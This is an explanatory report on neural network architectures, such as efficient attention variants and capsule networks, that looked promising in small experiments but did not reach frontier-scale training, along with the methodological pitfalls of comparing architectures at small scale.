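# Neural network architectures that looked promising at small scale but did not reach frontier training

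## What an architecture is and what counts as frontier training

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. The architecture is the fixed plan that specifies which operations the network applies, in what order, and how information passes between them.

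Researchers usually publish new architectures with results from small networks, and a few designs became famous for such results. Capsule networks (2017) bundle artificial neurons into groups that represent an object's pose as well as its presence. Neural Turing machines (2014) add a memory that the network can read and write. Hyena (2023) replaces attention, the operation most language models use to compare tokens with one another, with very long filters. RETRO (2021) retrieves passages from a text database while it predicts. None of the four became standard in the largest language models. For years the same seemed true of the many versions of attention that need less computation, until some very large models began to use them.

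### Layers, parameters and loss

Nearly all current language models descend from the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original model).

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two main steps. An attention step mixes information between tokens. A feed-forward step then processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to expand it from 512 to 2,048 entries, sets the negative entries to zero, and multiplies by another matrix to bring it back to 512. The entries of these matrices are parameters, and a single feed-forward step of this size has about 2.1 million of them. The original transformer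 had six layers to process the source sentence and six more to generate the translation.

Training starts from random parameters. The network reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss rises as the probability assigned to the actual next token falls. Measured in bits, the loss is one for a probability of one half, three for one eighth, and zero for certainty. The training procedure computes which direction to change each parameter in to lower the loss, moves all the parameters a little that way, and repeats with more text. Researchers comparing two architectures usually look first at the loss on text outside the training set.

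### Attention and its quadratic cost

For each token, an attention step computes three vectors by multiplying the token's current vector by three learned matrices. They are the query, the key and the value. Multiplying the query of one token with the key of another, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a single score for how much the second token matters to the first. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

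Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

QKᵀ is the table of all scores, with a row for every query and a column for every key. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, which turns every row into positive weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying these weights by V gives each token a weighted average of the values.

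In the formula, d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the score has variance d, so vectors with more entries tend to produce more extreme scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that extreme scores shrink the softmax's gradient, the signal for learning, almost to zero, so they divided the scores by √d. They ran eight attention operations in parallel in every layer, each with its own matrices and d = 64.

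A model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens, so transformers set the scores of those tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. Every token is still compared with every earlier one, which is called full attention.

For an input of 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, the table has 1,000 × 1,000, or one million, entries, and about half a million remain once tokens are barred from looking ahead. For 100,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, it has ten billion entries, and about five billion remain. Making the text 100 times longer therefore takes 10,000 times as much work.

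Vaswani and colleagues estimate that an attention layer needs on the order of n²·d operations to process n tokens, where d now means the length of the full token vector. A recurrent layer, the older design, which must finish one token before starting the next, needs on the order of n·d². Attention therefore takes less computation when the text has fewer tokens than the vector has entries, as was normal for single sentences in 2017. With vectors of 512 entries, attention takes about twice as much computation as recurrence at 1,000 tokens and nearly 200 times as much at 100,000. Attention became the standard anyway, partly because it can process all the tokens in parallel.

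The 2017 paper already suggested an obvious remedy, letting each token look only at a neighbourhood of r tokens. This reduces the computation to r·n·d, but information then needs up to n/r steps to cross the text. The Google team left the idea for future work. Restricting attention in this way is an early form of sparse attention, one of the two main branches of what researchers call efficient attention. The other, linear attention, summarises earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size. Reflection AI uses a neighbourhood of 512 tokens in five of every six layers of its language model Beam, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). On the short novel, such a layer makes about 51 million comparisons, while a full-attention layer makes five billion.

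### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write it as C = M × D, where M is the number of operations per token and D is the number of training tokens, in *ArchSpace*, a proposal for a public platform where researchers test and record architectures. M is roughly six times the number of parameters, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the network makes a prediction, and computing the corrections takes about four more operations per parameter.

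Many large models are mixtures of experts, which activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Beam has 501 billion parameters and activates 23.4 billion. Only the active parameters count in the training compute calculation, so the total parameter count can make a training run look far bigger than it was.

These runs have grown enormously. Vaswani's team trained their larger transformer for three and a half days on eight graphics processors (GPUs), using 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months after the early 2010s. For the leading language models, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates growth of about five times a year since 2020. The largest training run it knew of in September 2026 was for Grok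 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about twenty million times the compute of the 2017 translation model.

### The route from paper to full run

Researchers usually first test a new design on a toy task, such as reproducing a string of symbols from memory, that isolates the ability they care about. A doctoral student can do this with one GPU.

Next come standard benchmarks, the public tests on which researchers report scores. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) is typical of this step. It covers networks of 340 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens and networks of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion. It compares each kind of linear attention, alone and in four mixtures with full attention, on question answering and on recall from long texts. Public money often pays for work at this stage. The acknowledgements of *Complex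 KDA* (2026), a study of one linear attention design, list the Swiss National Science Foundation, the European Commission and time on publicly funded supercomputers in Italy, Germany, Portugal and Spain.

The third step is to compare the two networks at equal compute, because their benchmark scores are hard to interpret if one had more compute than the other. Wang and colleagues prescribe five budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. They fit a curve of loss against compute for the old design and the new one, then train a model of one billion parameters on 160 billion tokens to check whether the gain holds. In the most thorough version, researchers also try four to six model sizes at every budget and tune the training settings for each, for example with a grid of 16 combinations. This requires 320 to 480 training runs and about 10²² FLOP, ten times the compute used to train the final model. Few university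 groups can afford it, and Wang and colleagues remark that academic evaluations often stop at a single small comparison.

Companies routinely run the same test. Reflection AI tested each proposed change to Beam by training models at several sizes, from 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and estimating how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1.10 would mean the old recipe needed 10 percent more compute, and the company treated anything within 5 percent of 1 as noise. Its engineers occasionally combined the successful changes and trained a model at the next size up.

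Companies almost always pay for the fourth step, training a medium-sized model, and the steps after it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares two kinds of linear attention in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. One of them, Kimi Delta Attention, lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points, so the developers used it in their 80-billion-parameter model.

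The last step is the full run. Beam trained for just under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs, followed by four weeks of reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward) on about 10,500. The inventor of a design usually stops paying for it between the third step and the fifth, and its future then depends on whether a company with a large cluster adopts it.

### Frontier run, reaching scale and lag

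In this report, a frontier training run is one that trains a general-purpose model with at least about a tenth of the largest known training compute of its time. In September 2026 the threshold was about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶. If the largest training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a run that equals the record today will fall below the threshold in about 17 months.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses the same kind of moving threshold, set at half, one and one and a half orders of magnitude below the largest model. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Models*, reserves "frontier" for models that were among the top ten by training compute at release, and calls any model above 10²³ FLOP "large-scale". The fixed threshold is now too low to be useful here, since the record is 5,000 times higher. The top-ten rule is too strict, since Epoch AI's forecast of model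 counts extrapolates to around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, most of which would not qualify. A factor of ten is between the two in strictness, but it is a convention, and a different one would reclassify some cases.

"Known" is a limitation because developers of the newest models seldom publish their compute. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts one 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If this outsider's guess is right, the line belongs at 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

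| Training run | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger 2017 transformer (Vaswani and colleagues) | – | – | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Larger test model in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* | 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| Final test model of Wang and colleagues | 1 billion | 160 billion | 1 × 10²¹ |
| Beam (*Beam Model Technical Report*) | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
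| Grok 4 (Epoch AI) | – | – | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The three middle figures are six times active parameters times tokens, and the one for Beam leaves out reinforcement learning.

A design reaches scale when a frontier training run uses it as a core part of the network. The lag is the time from the first paper that builds and tests the design to that first use. Neighbourhood attention appears in the 2017 transformer paper only as a suggestion, so its lag is not counted from that paper. Some companies keep the architectures of their largest models secret, so a lag estimated from public documents may be too long.

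The case histories end in one of five ways, as things stood in December 2026:

1. Nobody trained the design beyond small scale, at least in public.
2. Researchers trained it large in another field, such as biology or image recognition, but no general-purpose model of frontier size used it.
3. A developer put it into a large language model and dropped it from later ones.
4. Another method took over its job, so that the need it was meant to meet disappeared even though the idea worked.
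5. It reached scale late, after years in which a fair observer would have filed it under one of the other four.

A design can fit two of these descriptions at once, and which ones it fits can change over time. Only the last is permanent, because once a design has reached scale, that remains true.

Whether Beam counts as frontier training depends on the definition. It has half a trillion parameters, and Reflection AI advertises its "frontier level reasoning", but its pretraining used about 150 times less compute than Grok 4 and 15 times less than the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Reinforcement learning used about 1.7 times as much GPU time as pretraining, but even if the GPUs had performed as many operations per hour as in pretraining, the total would still be below 10²⁵ FLOP. Beam's use of sliding-window attention in five of every six layers therefore does not count as that design reaching scale,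 though it would under the 10²³ FLOP threshold.

The share of layers can be just as misleading. Moonshot AI's largest model has 69 layers of linear attention and 24 of full attention, according to the *Kimi K3* model card. Full attention is still a core part of the model, because no other layer gives a token direct access to every earlier one. Whether K3's linear attention has reached scale depends on the training compute. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 104 billion active parameters, and at that size pretraining alone would cross the compute threshold only after about 80 trillion tokens. K3's predecessor was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025).

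## What a good result at small scale shows

A design is promising at small scale when it beats a named baseline on a stated task with a stated amount of training compute. The claim that a new network "beats the transformer" means little unless the reader knows which transformer it beat, on which task, and after how much training.

*How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, treats comparing architectures as an optimisation problem. The researcher fixes a budget of some resource, makes the best use of it with each architecture, and checks which one reaches the lowest loss. The winner may depend on which resource is fixed. Papers commonly fix the number of parameters, the training compute, or the running time on a given machine. A single comparison cannot show that one design improves relative to another as compute grows, because that claim is about the whole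 curve of loss against compute.

### Parameters, compute and running time

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues trained dozens of modified transformers under the same conditions and recorded the size, amount of computation, speed and final loss of each. A few of their results show how far these measures can diverge.

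| Design | Parameters | Operations (trillions) | Training steps per second | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline transformer | 223 million | 11.1 | 3.50 | 1.838 |
| SwiGLU | 223 million | 11.1 | 3.53 | 1.789 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 232 million | 16.3 | 2.24 | 1.821 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100 million | 11.7 | 3.18 | 1.758 |
| Evolved Transformer | 217 million | 9.9 | 3.09 | 1.863 |
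| Funnel Transformer | 223 million | 1.9 | 4.30 | 1.918 |

SwiGLU, which adds a multiplicative gate to the feed-forward step, is the easiest result to interpret because it lowered the loss without adding parameters or computation. The mixture of softmaxes, which averages several predictions for the next token, beat the baseline at nearly equal parameters but needed 47 percent more operations. This table doesn't show how well the baseline would have done with the same extra computation. The Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, beat its baseline at nearly equal compute but had to hold five times as many parameters in memory.

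Fewer operations do not guarantee a shorter run either. The Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers, used a sixth of the baseline's operations but ran only 23 percent faster. The Evolved Transformer, found by automated search, used fewer operations than the baseline and ran slower. Part of the reason is that a GPU computes faster than it can move data. FlashAttention reduces data movement by computing ordinary attention in chunks that fit the chip's fast memory. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), it cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes without changing the number of operations.

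### How many modifications survive a common test

Narang and colleagues investigated why so few of the changes proposed to the Transformer since 2017 had caught on. They rebuilt the changes in one Google codebase, trained each version on 34 billion tokens of web text with the same settings, and tested it on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They also trained each version separately on English–German translation. To catch mistakes in the new code, they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check it. The six who replied all approved it.

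The researchers' main table lists 51 variants and is one of the few counts in this field that include the failures. Fifteen variants finished with a lower loss than the baseline. Eight of these had more parameters, and some of those also needed more computation. The other seven were five versions of the gated feed-forward step, a simpler way of rescaling the vectors between layers, and a transformer with 18 thinner layers instead of 12. The thinner layers lowered the loss by 0.007, hardly more than the variation the researchers measured between repeated short runs of the baseline.

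The team considered five explanations: unusual code, unrepresentative tasks, a lack of tuning, faulty reimplementation, and a general failure of modifications to transfer beyond the code and tasks of their inventors. They settled on the last, which nearly restates the result. More informatively, they observed that several of the winners, including the Switch Transformer, had originated in the same codebase they used for the test. That fits their conjecture that part of a published gain depends on details of implementation. The study included no linear attention and no text longer than 512 tokens, so it could not test the main advantage of designs for long inputs.

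Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the exercise with newer ideas and bigger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They tested 19 modifications in a model of 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 23 billion tokens, and judged them by the average score on 12 benchmarks. They first trained the baseline three times to see how much the score varies by chance, and found a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points.

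Six of the 19 modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations. But a test that wrongly accepts a useless change 5 percent of the time has a 62 percent chance of accepting at least one of 19 useless changes (1 − 0.95¹⁹). After the researchers corrected for this, two modifications remained. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, added 0.9 points to a baseline score of 48.3 percent. HybridNorm changes where in each layer the network rescales its vectors. Training with it broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

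All seven promising modifications that the team trained to completion at 3 billion parameters stayed ahead of the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Their ranking changed a great deal, however, with Softpick falling from first to sixth. All seven were compared with one run of the larger baseline, so these results are weaker evidence than seven independent results would be.

The designs that won in 2021 are still in use. Zhao and colleagues built their baseline with SwiGLU and the simpler rescaling method because both are now standard in open model families such as Llama and Qwen. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. A shared test at small scale seems to be a decent way to pick out modest refinements, but it is much less reliable for a design that replaces a central part of the network.

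### When the ranking changes with size

A fair test can pick the wrong design, as this invented example shows. Let C be the training compute relative to a small test run, so C = 1 is the test itself. Suppose design A has loss 4.0 · C^(−0.05) and design B has loss 3.8 · C^(−0.04).

| Compute C | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 3.16 |
| 10,000 | 2.52 | 2.63 |
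| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 2.19 |

B wins the test by 5 percent. The curves cross where C^0.01 = 4.0/3.8, at C ≈ 170, and beyond that A leads by a growing margin. Compute can realistically grow by a factor of a million between a small test and frontier training. At six operations per parameter per token, training each of the larger models of Zhao and colleagues took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a millionth of the compute of Grok 4.

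The five budgets that Wang and colleagues prescribe cover a hundredfold range. If the smallest were the test run, B would win at all five, and only the fitted curves would show that A was about to overtake it. This is a good argument for the ladder, and the four smaller budgets together add just 44 percent to the compute of the largest. But the forecast is very sensitive to the estimated difference between the exponents. The curves would cross at C ≈ 31 if the true difference were 0.015, and at about 28,500 if it were 0.005.

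For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models, covering ten architectures in up to five sizes, from about 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They found that the best architecture did change with size. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the Evolved Transformer scored 66.2 at the second-smallest size, against 65.3 for the ordinary transformer. At the largest size it scored 78.3 against 81.5. Its lead at the smaller size was not over a model of equal size, because it had 79 million parameters and the ordinary transformer had 60 million.

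The researchers also fitted a straight line to each design's results, where a steeper slope meant that loss improved more as operations increased. The ordinary transformer had the steepest slope, at 0.54, although it was not the best design at every size. Performer, a form of linear attention, had a slope of 0.25. From the third size to the fourth, Performer's loss improved by 2.7 percent and the transformer's by 8.4 percent. The researchers advised caution about using a design that drastically changes attention in an expensive training run, and thought this risk might explain why most leading language models stayed close to the original transformer.

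That advice was reasonable in 2022, but individual slopes are poor predictors. The Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, had a slope of 0.23, lower than Performer's, yet mixtures of experts later became common in very large models. Tay and colleagues warned that they had scaled up their largest Switch model badly. They also trained every size for the same number of steps, so their slopes reflect only growth in model size, whereas developers of large models also increase the amount of training text.

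The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the recurrent network that many language models used before 2017, is a stronger case of an advantage that grows with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The estimated factor is about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. By contrast, the gap between a modern transformer and an older-style one appeared to stay constant with scale, as did the gap between two common training algorithms. If this holds generally, a small test can accurately measure the benefit of a refinement but give a badly wrong estimate for a replacement architecture.

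Designs that perform equally well in a small test can also differ at larger scale. *Kunlun* (2026) presents a recommendation model and compares it with a rival, InterFormer. At the smallest size, each improved on an older baseline by 0.31 percent. At 30 times the operations, Kunlun improved on it by 0.79 percent and InterFormer by 0.50 percent. The comparison comes from Kunlun's developers, who had good reason to tune their own model well.

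### Gains that depend on compute

Sanderson and colleagues tried to sort past advances by whether they need scale. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the old method's compute divided by the new method's at equal performance. Reflection AI used the same kind of ratio to judge changes to Beam. In the invented example, A needs 2.8 times as much compute as B to match B's result in the test run, but at C = 1,000,000, B needs 8.8 times as much as A to match A's result.

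An advance is compute-independent if its gain is similar at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it does little or even hurts at low compute but helps at high compute. Estimates from published results put the gain at a factor of 20 to 50 for the transformer, 7 to 11 for mixtures of experts and 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention. All three are classed as compute-dependent. Two compute-independent methods, layer normalisation (which rescales each vector) and rotary position embedding (which marks a token's position by rotating its query and key), each gained a factor of about 1.7. These estimates mix different hardware, data and definitions of compute use, so only their rough sizes are reliable.

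Then they ran their own test on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embedding and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

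Sanderson and colleagues interpret the first two rows as compute-dependent methods whose gains are starting to appear. The evidence for this is thin, because the larger model is little more than twice the size of the smaller one and the methods only return to rough parity with the baseline. Both methods also finished with a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which should give a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition. The supposedly compute-independent gains shrank, and the combined gain fell by almost half. Sparse attention raises a further doubt, because its advantage grows with the length of the text, which a developer can increase without increasing the training compute.

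In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a newsletter article about the same study, Josephson (2025) guessed that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the total historical gain. That figure relies on the literature estimates, especially the one for the transformer, and the small experiment does little to support it.

### Weak baselines, tuning and benchmarks

The easiest way to produce a promising result is to compare a new design with an old model. A 2026 experiment gave an idea of how much this can distort the comparison. The experimenters took a published model recipe (architecture and training settings) and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained combinations of the two on budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At the top budget, the newer text was worth a 12-fold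 increase in compute and the newer recipes a 3.7-fold increase. A new architecture that is no better than the old one could therefore look like a breakthrough if its inventor trained it on recent text and took the baseline's score from an old paper.

The experiment does not settle how much architecture matters in large models, since its largest budget was 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's. Small models may benefit more than large ones from clean text because they have little capacity to waste. Many changes to the recipe are also meant to keep huge runs stable or to fit long texts into memory, and they make little difference in a run this small. The other evidence on progress does not settle the question either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for less progress than earlier estimates suggested, and some readers attributed the difference to better data. Alex Fogelson,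 a co-author, replied that the paper does not claim this.

Differences in tuning are harder to control. If a researcher spends a month adjusting a new design but takes the baseline's settings from somewhere else, the comparison partly measures the extra tuning. Narang and colleagues kept the settings fixed, arguing that a truly useful change should work without much adjustment. They made one exception to see what tuning could do, using the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its loss early in training was 2.40, against 2.18 for the baseline. Only two of 25 new configurations improved on that first attempt, and the best reached 2.265, which closed more than half of the gap but was still worse than the baseline. Fixed settings also introduce bias, however, because people developed them for ordinary transformers.

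Poor tuning also spoils the forecasts from small runs. Researchers often fit a formula such as

L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, L∞ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and the remaining constants come from the small runs. *How to scale your HEP ML models* traces disagreements between published fits to uneven tuning, to badly matched training schedules in the small runs, and to different ways of counting parameters. An error in the exponent of the size discussed above is easily enough to turn a predicted winner into a loser.

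The choice of benchmark can mislead even when the baseline is strong. Zhao and colleagues tested sigmoid attention, in which the weights in a row need not add up to one. Its loss was only 2.4 percent above the baseline's, but its benchmark average was 16 points lower. In the 2021 study, loss correlated closely with language-understanding scores (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less closely with scores for question answering from memory (0.69). A design may also do well on specialised tests such as Long Range Arena, a suite of tasks with long inputs, but poorly at ordinary language.

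### Designs dropped too early

All of these problems make designs look more promising than they are, but a small test can also reject a design that would have been useful later. Nobody keeps a list of such cases because the rejected designs are mostly forgotten. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, was nearly one of them. It makes the parallel attention operations in a layer share one set of keys and values. Training took about as long as before and the predictions were slightly worse, so the design offered no benefit by the usual measures. But it generated text much faster, cutting the time per token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds in the original tests. That speed mattered far more once companies were running large models for many users, and several large language models, including Google's PaLM, adopted the design.

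Some of the failures in the 2026 test may belong here as well. Attention residuals, which let each layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, lowered the small model's score by 6 points, though Moonshot AI's Kimi team had reported benefits in a large mixture of experts. Results conflict in the same way for Hyper-Connections, which run several parallel channels between layers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that both designs might help at sizes they could not reach, and their version of Hyper-Connections left out part of the original mechanism. Their result is good evidence against adding either design to a small model with standard settings, but it has little bearing on a model several hundred times larger.

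How often this happens depends on what counts as a small test. Tom Davidson argues that scientists can extrapolate from modest experiments, and points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford frontier runs. Josephson partly agrees but replies that "small" at a leading company now means dozens or hundreds of top-end GPUs, enough to reveal many gains that need compute. A university group testing the same design on a single GPU may see only that it performs worse than the baseline.

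## Capsule networks

Capsule networks grew out of Geoffrey Hinton's objections to convolutional networks, the standard design for images in 2017. A convolutional network slides small learned filters over an image, so a filter for a curved edge responds wherever such an edge appears. Many of these networks then apply max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. Small shifts of an object then have little effect on the output, but the network loses the exact position of each feature, so it may mistake a jumble of eyes and mouths for a face.

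Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks then at Google, proposed an alternative with two colleagues in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017). They called max pooling a very primitive way of choosing which information to pass to the next layer, and argued that convolutional networks cope badly with new viewpoints. Sliding filters across an image handles shifts in position, but not rotation, stretching or skew. Copying every filter for every combination of these soon becomes impractical, since ten steps each for rotation, skew, width and height would take 10,000 copies. Collecting labelled images of all the combinations would be no easier.

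### Parts that predict wholes

A capsule is a small group of neurons whose outputs form a vector. The length of the vector, always below 1, represents the probability that a particular object or part is present. The vector's direction represents the pose (position, size and orientation) and other properties, such as the thickness of a pen stroke. When the object turns, only the direction should change.

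A nose has the same place within a face from every viewpoint, so a single learned matrix can convert the pose of a nose into the pose of the face it would belong to. If the face poses computed from the nose and the mouth agree, the two probably belong to the same face. For each image, the strong connections between parts and wholes would form a new parse tree, a diagram of what belongs to what. Hinton and two co-authors had published an earlier version in 2011, but its users had to supply the matrices.

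The 2017 paper added routing by agreement, a procedure for finding the connections between capsules. Let uᵢ be the output of lower capsule i and Wᵢⱼ the learned matrix between capsule i and upper capsule j.

1. Each lower capsule produces a prediction vector for each upper capsule, ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ.
2. Each pair has a routing score bᵢⱼ, which starts at zero. A softmax over the upper capsules turns the scores of each lower capsule into coupling coefficients cᵢⱼ.
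3. Each upper capsule adds up its weighted predictions, sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼûᵢⱼ.
4. The squashing function brings the length of this sum below 1 and keeps its direction: vⱼ = |sⱼ|² / (1 + |sⱼ|²) · sⱼ / |sⱼ|.
5. Each routing score grows by the scalar product of prediction and output, ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ, which is large when the two agree.

The published network runs steps 2 to 5 three times. Training sets the matrices, but the network computes new coupling coefficients for each image.

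Take two lower capsules, 1 and 2, and two upper capsules, A and B, with these invented predictions:

| | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Capsule 2 | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |

All scores start at zero, so every coupling coefficient is 0.5. The sum for A is (2, 0), and squashing reduces its length from 2 to 4/5 = 0.8. The predictions for B mostly cancel, which leaves a sum of (0, 0.5), and squashing reduces its length to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The scores for A rise by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for both lower capsules. The scores for B change by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 for capsule 1 and by −0.2 for capsule 2. After the next softmax, capsule 1 sends 77 percent of its output to A and capsule 2 sends 86 percent. These coefficients raise the length of A to 0.91 and lower the length of B to 0.09.

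### Results on small images

The 2017 network is shallow. Two convolutional layers produce 1,152 capsules of 8 entries each, and routing connects these to ten capsules of 16 entries, one for each digit. The loss pushes the length of the correct digit's capsule above 0.9 and the lengths of the others below 0.1. A small decoder network reconstructs the image from the correct capsule's vector, and a small extra loss on reconstruction errors encourages the vector to encode the digit's shape.

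| Task | Capsule error | Capsule parameters | Convolutional error | Convolutional parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.25% | 8.2 million | 0.39% | 35.4 million |
| Pairs of overlapping digits | 5.2% | 11.4 million | 8.1% | 24.6 million |

MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the error rates in the first row amount to about 25 mistakes for the capsule network and 39 for the baseline. Routing contributed little to this result. Without the decoder, three rounds of routing gave an error of 0.35 percent, and a single round, in which all coupling coefficients stay equal, gave 0.34 percent. Routing helped more on the overlapping digits, where the second and third rounds cut the error from 7.5 to 5.2 percent. The baseline for that task was strong, since the team had widened it until its accuracy stopped improving.

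The team also tested robustness by training networks only on shifted digits and then evaluating them on affNIST, a set of rotated, skewed and stretched digits. The capsule network classified 79 percent of these correctly and a convolutional network 66 percent, although both scored about 99.2 percent on ordinary digits.

Capsule networks had more difficulty with photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, an ensemble of seven capsule networks had an error of 10.6 percent, about what convolutional networks achieved when first tried on it. The paper gives no parameter count for these networks. Sabour and colleagues blamed the varied backgrounds, because capsules work best when they can account for everything in the picture. They compared capsule research to research on recurrent networks for speech recognition around 2000, with many small insights still to come.

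The same three researchers revised the design in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (2018). They represented each capsule's pose as a matrix and its probability of presence as a separate number. The new method treats routing as clustering, as Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2023) explain in *Vanishing Activations*. It alternates between two steps. One assigns each lower capsule to upper capsules in proportion to how well their poses fit, and the other resets each upper pose to the weighted average of its members.

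The natural test for capsule networks is smallNORB, a set of stereo photographs whose test images show new objects from unseen viewpoints. The 2017 network had an error of 2.7 percent on it, matching the best result known at the time. *An Algorithm for Routing Capsules in All Domains* (Heinsen, 2019) reduced the error to 0.9 percent with another routing method and fewer parameters than earlier capsule models. Recognising objects from new angles remained the best argument for capsules, and even critics Everett and colleagues accept that capsules still perform best on small datasets of this kind.

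### A better baseline

*Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) attributed much of the capsule network's advantage on distorted digits to a weak baseline. The 2017 baseline used smaller filters than the capsule network and lacked global average pooling, which averages each filter's responses over the whole image. Gu, Tresp and Hu added global average pooling and an output layer to the capsule network's own two convolutional layers and trained the result. With 5.3 million parameters, it scored 94.1 percent on affNIST, against 79 percent for a capsule network with 13.5 million. In this comparison, pooling, which Hinton had wanted to replace, gave better robustness than routing.

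They then changed one component at a time, starting from a simplified capsule network for the distorted digits and from the standard one for the overlapping digits.

| Component | Distorted digits, with it | Without it | Overlapping digits, with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 90.1% | 93.6% | 93.3% | 90.1% |
| Separate matrix for each lower capsule | 80.5% | 93.6% | 93.3% | 86.4% |
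| Squashing | 93.6% | 80.4% | 93.3% | 87.2% |
| Reconstruction by the decoder | 93.6% | 93.5% | 93.3% | 90.2% |
| Capsule loss instead of the usual one | 93.6% | 94.7% | 93.3% | 91.2% |

Routing and separate matrices, the two most distinctive parts of the design, lowered accuracy on distorted digits and raised it on overlapping ones. Gu and colleagues attribute the gain on overlapping digits to capacity, since more adjustable weights make it easier to separate two digits. Global average pooling does badly on overlapping digits because it merges the whole picture into one number per filter, so Hinton's complaint about pooling holds for that task. But a convolutional network with large filters and ordinary fully connected layers scored 97.1 percent on the overlapping digits, against 95.2 percent for capsules.

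Gu and colleagues acknowledge that no single convolutional network performed best in every comparison, and their study covers only simple images and the 2017 form of routing. Even so, it removes the main evidence that capsules had a general advantage at small scale.

### ImageNet and object detection

Routing needs more parameters and computation as images get larger and classes more numerous, because each lower capsule has a separate matrix for each upper capsule. For MNIST, there are 1,152 × 10 pairs with 8 × 16 weights each, or about 1.5 million parameters. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) calculated that the same layer would have 44.3 billion parameters for ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, at 224 × 224 pixels. That is nearly twice as many as the language model Beam uses for each token. Attention avoids this growth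 because all tokens share the same three matrices. Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google also found that the software of the time ran capsule code slowly.

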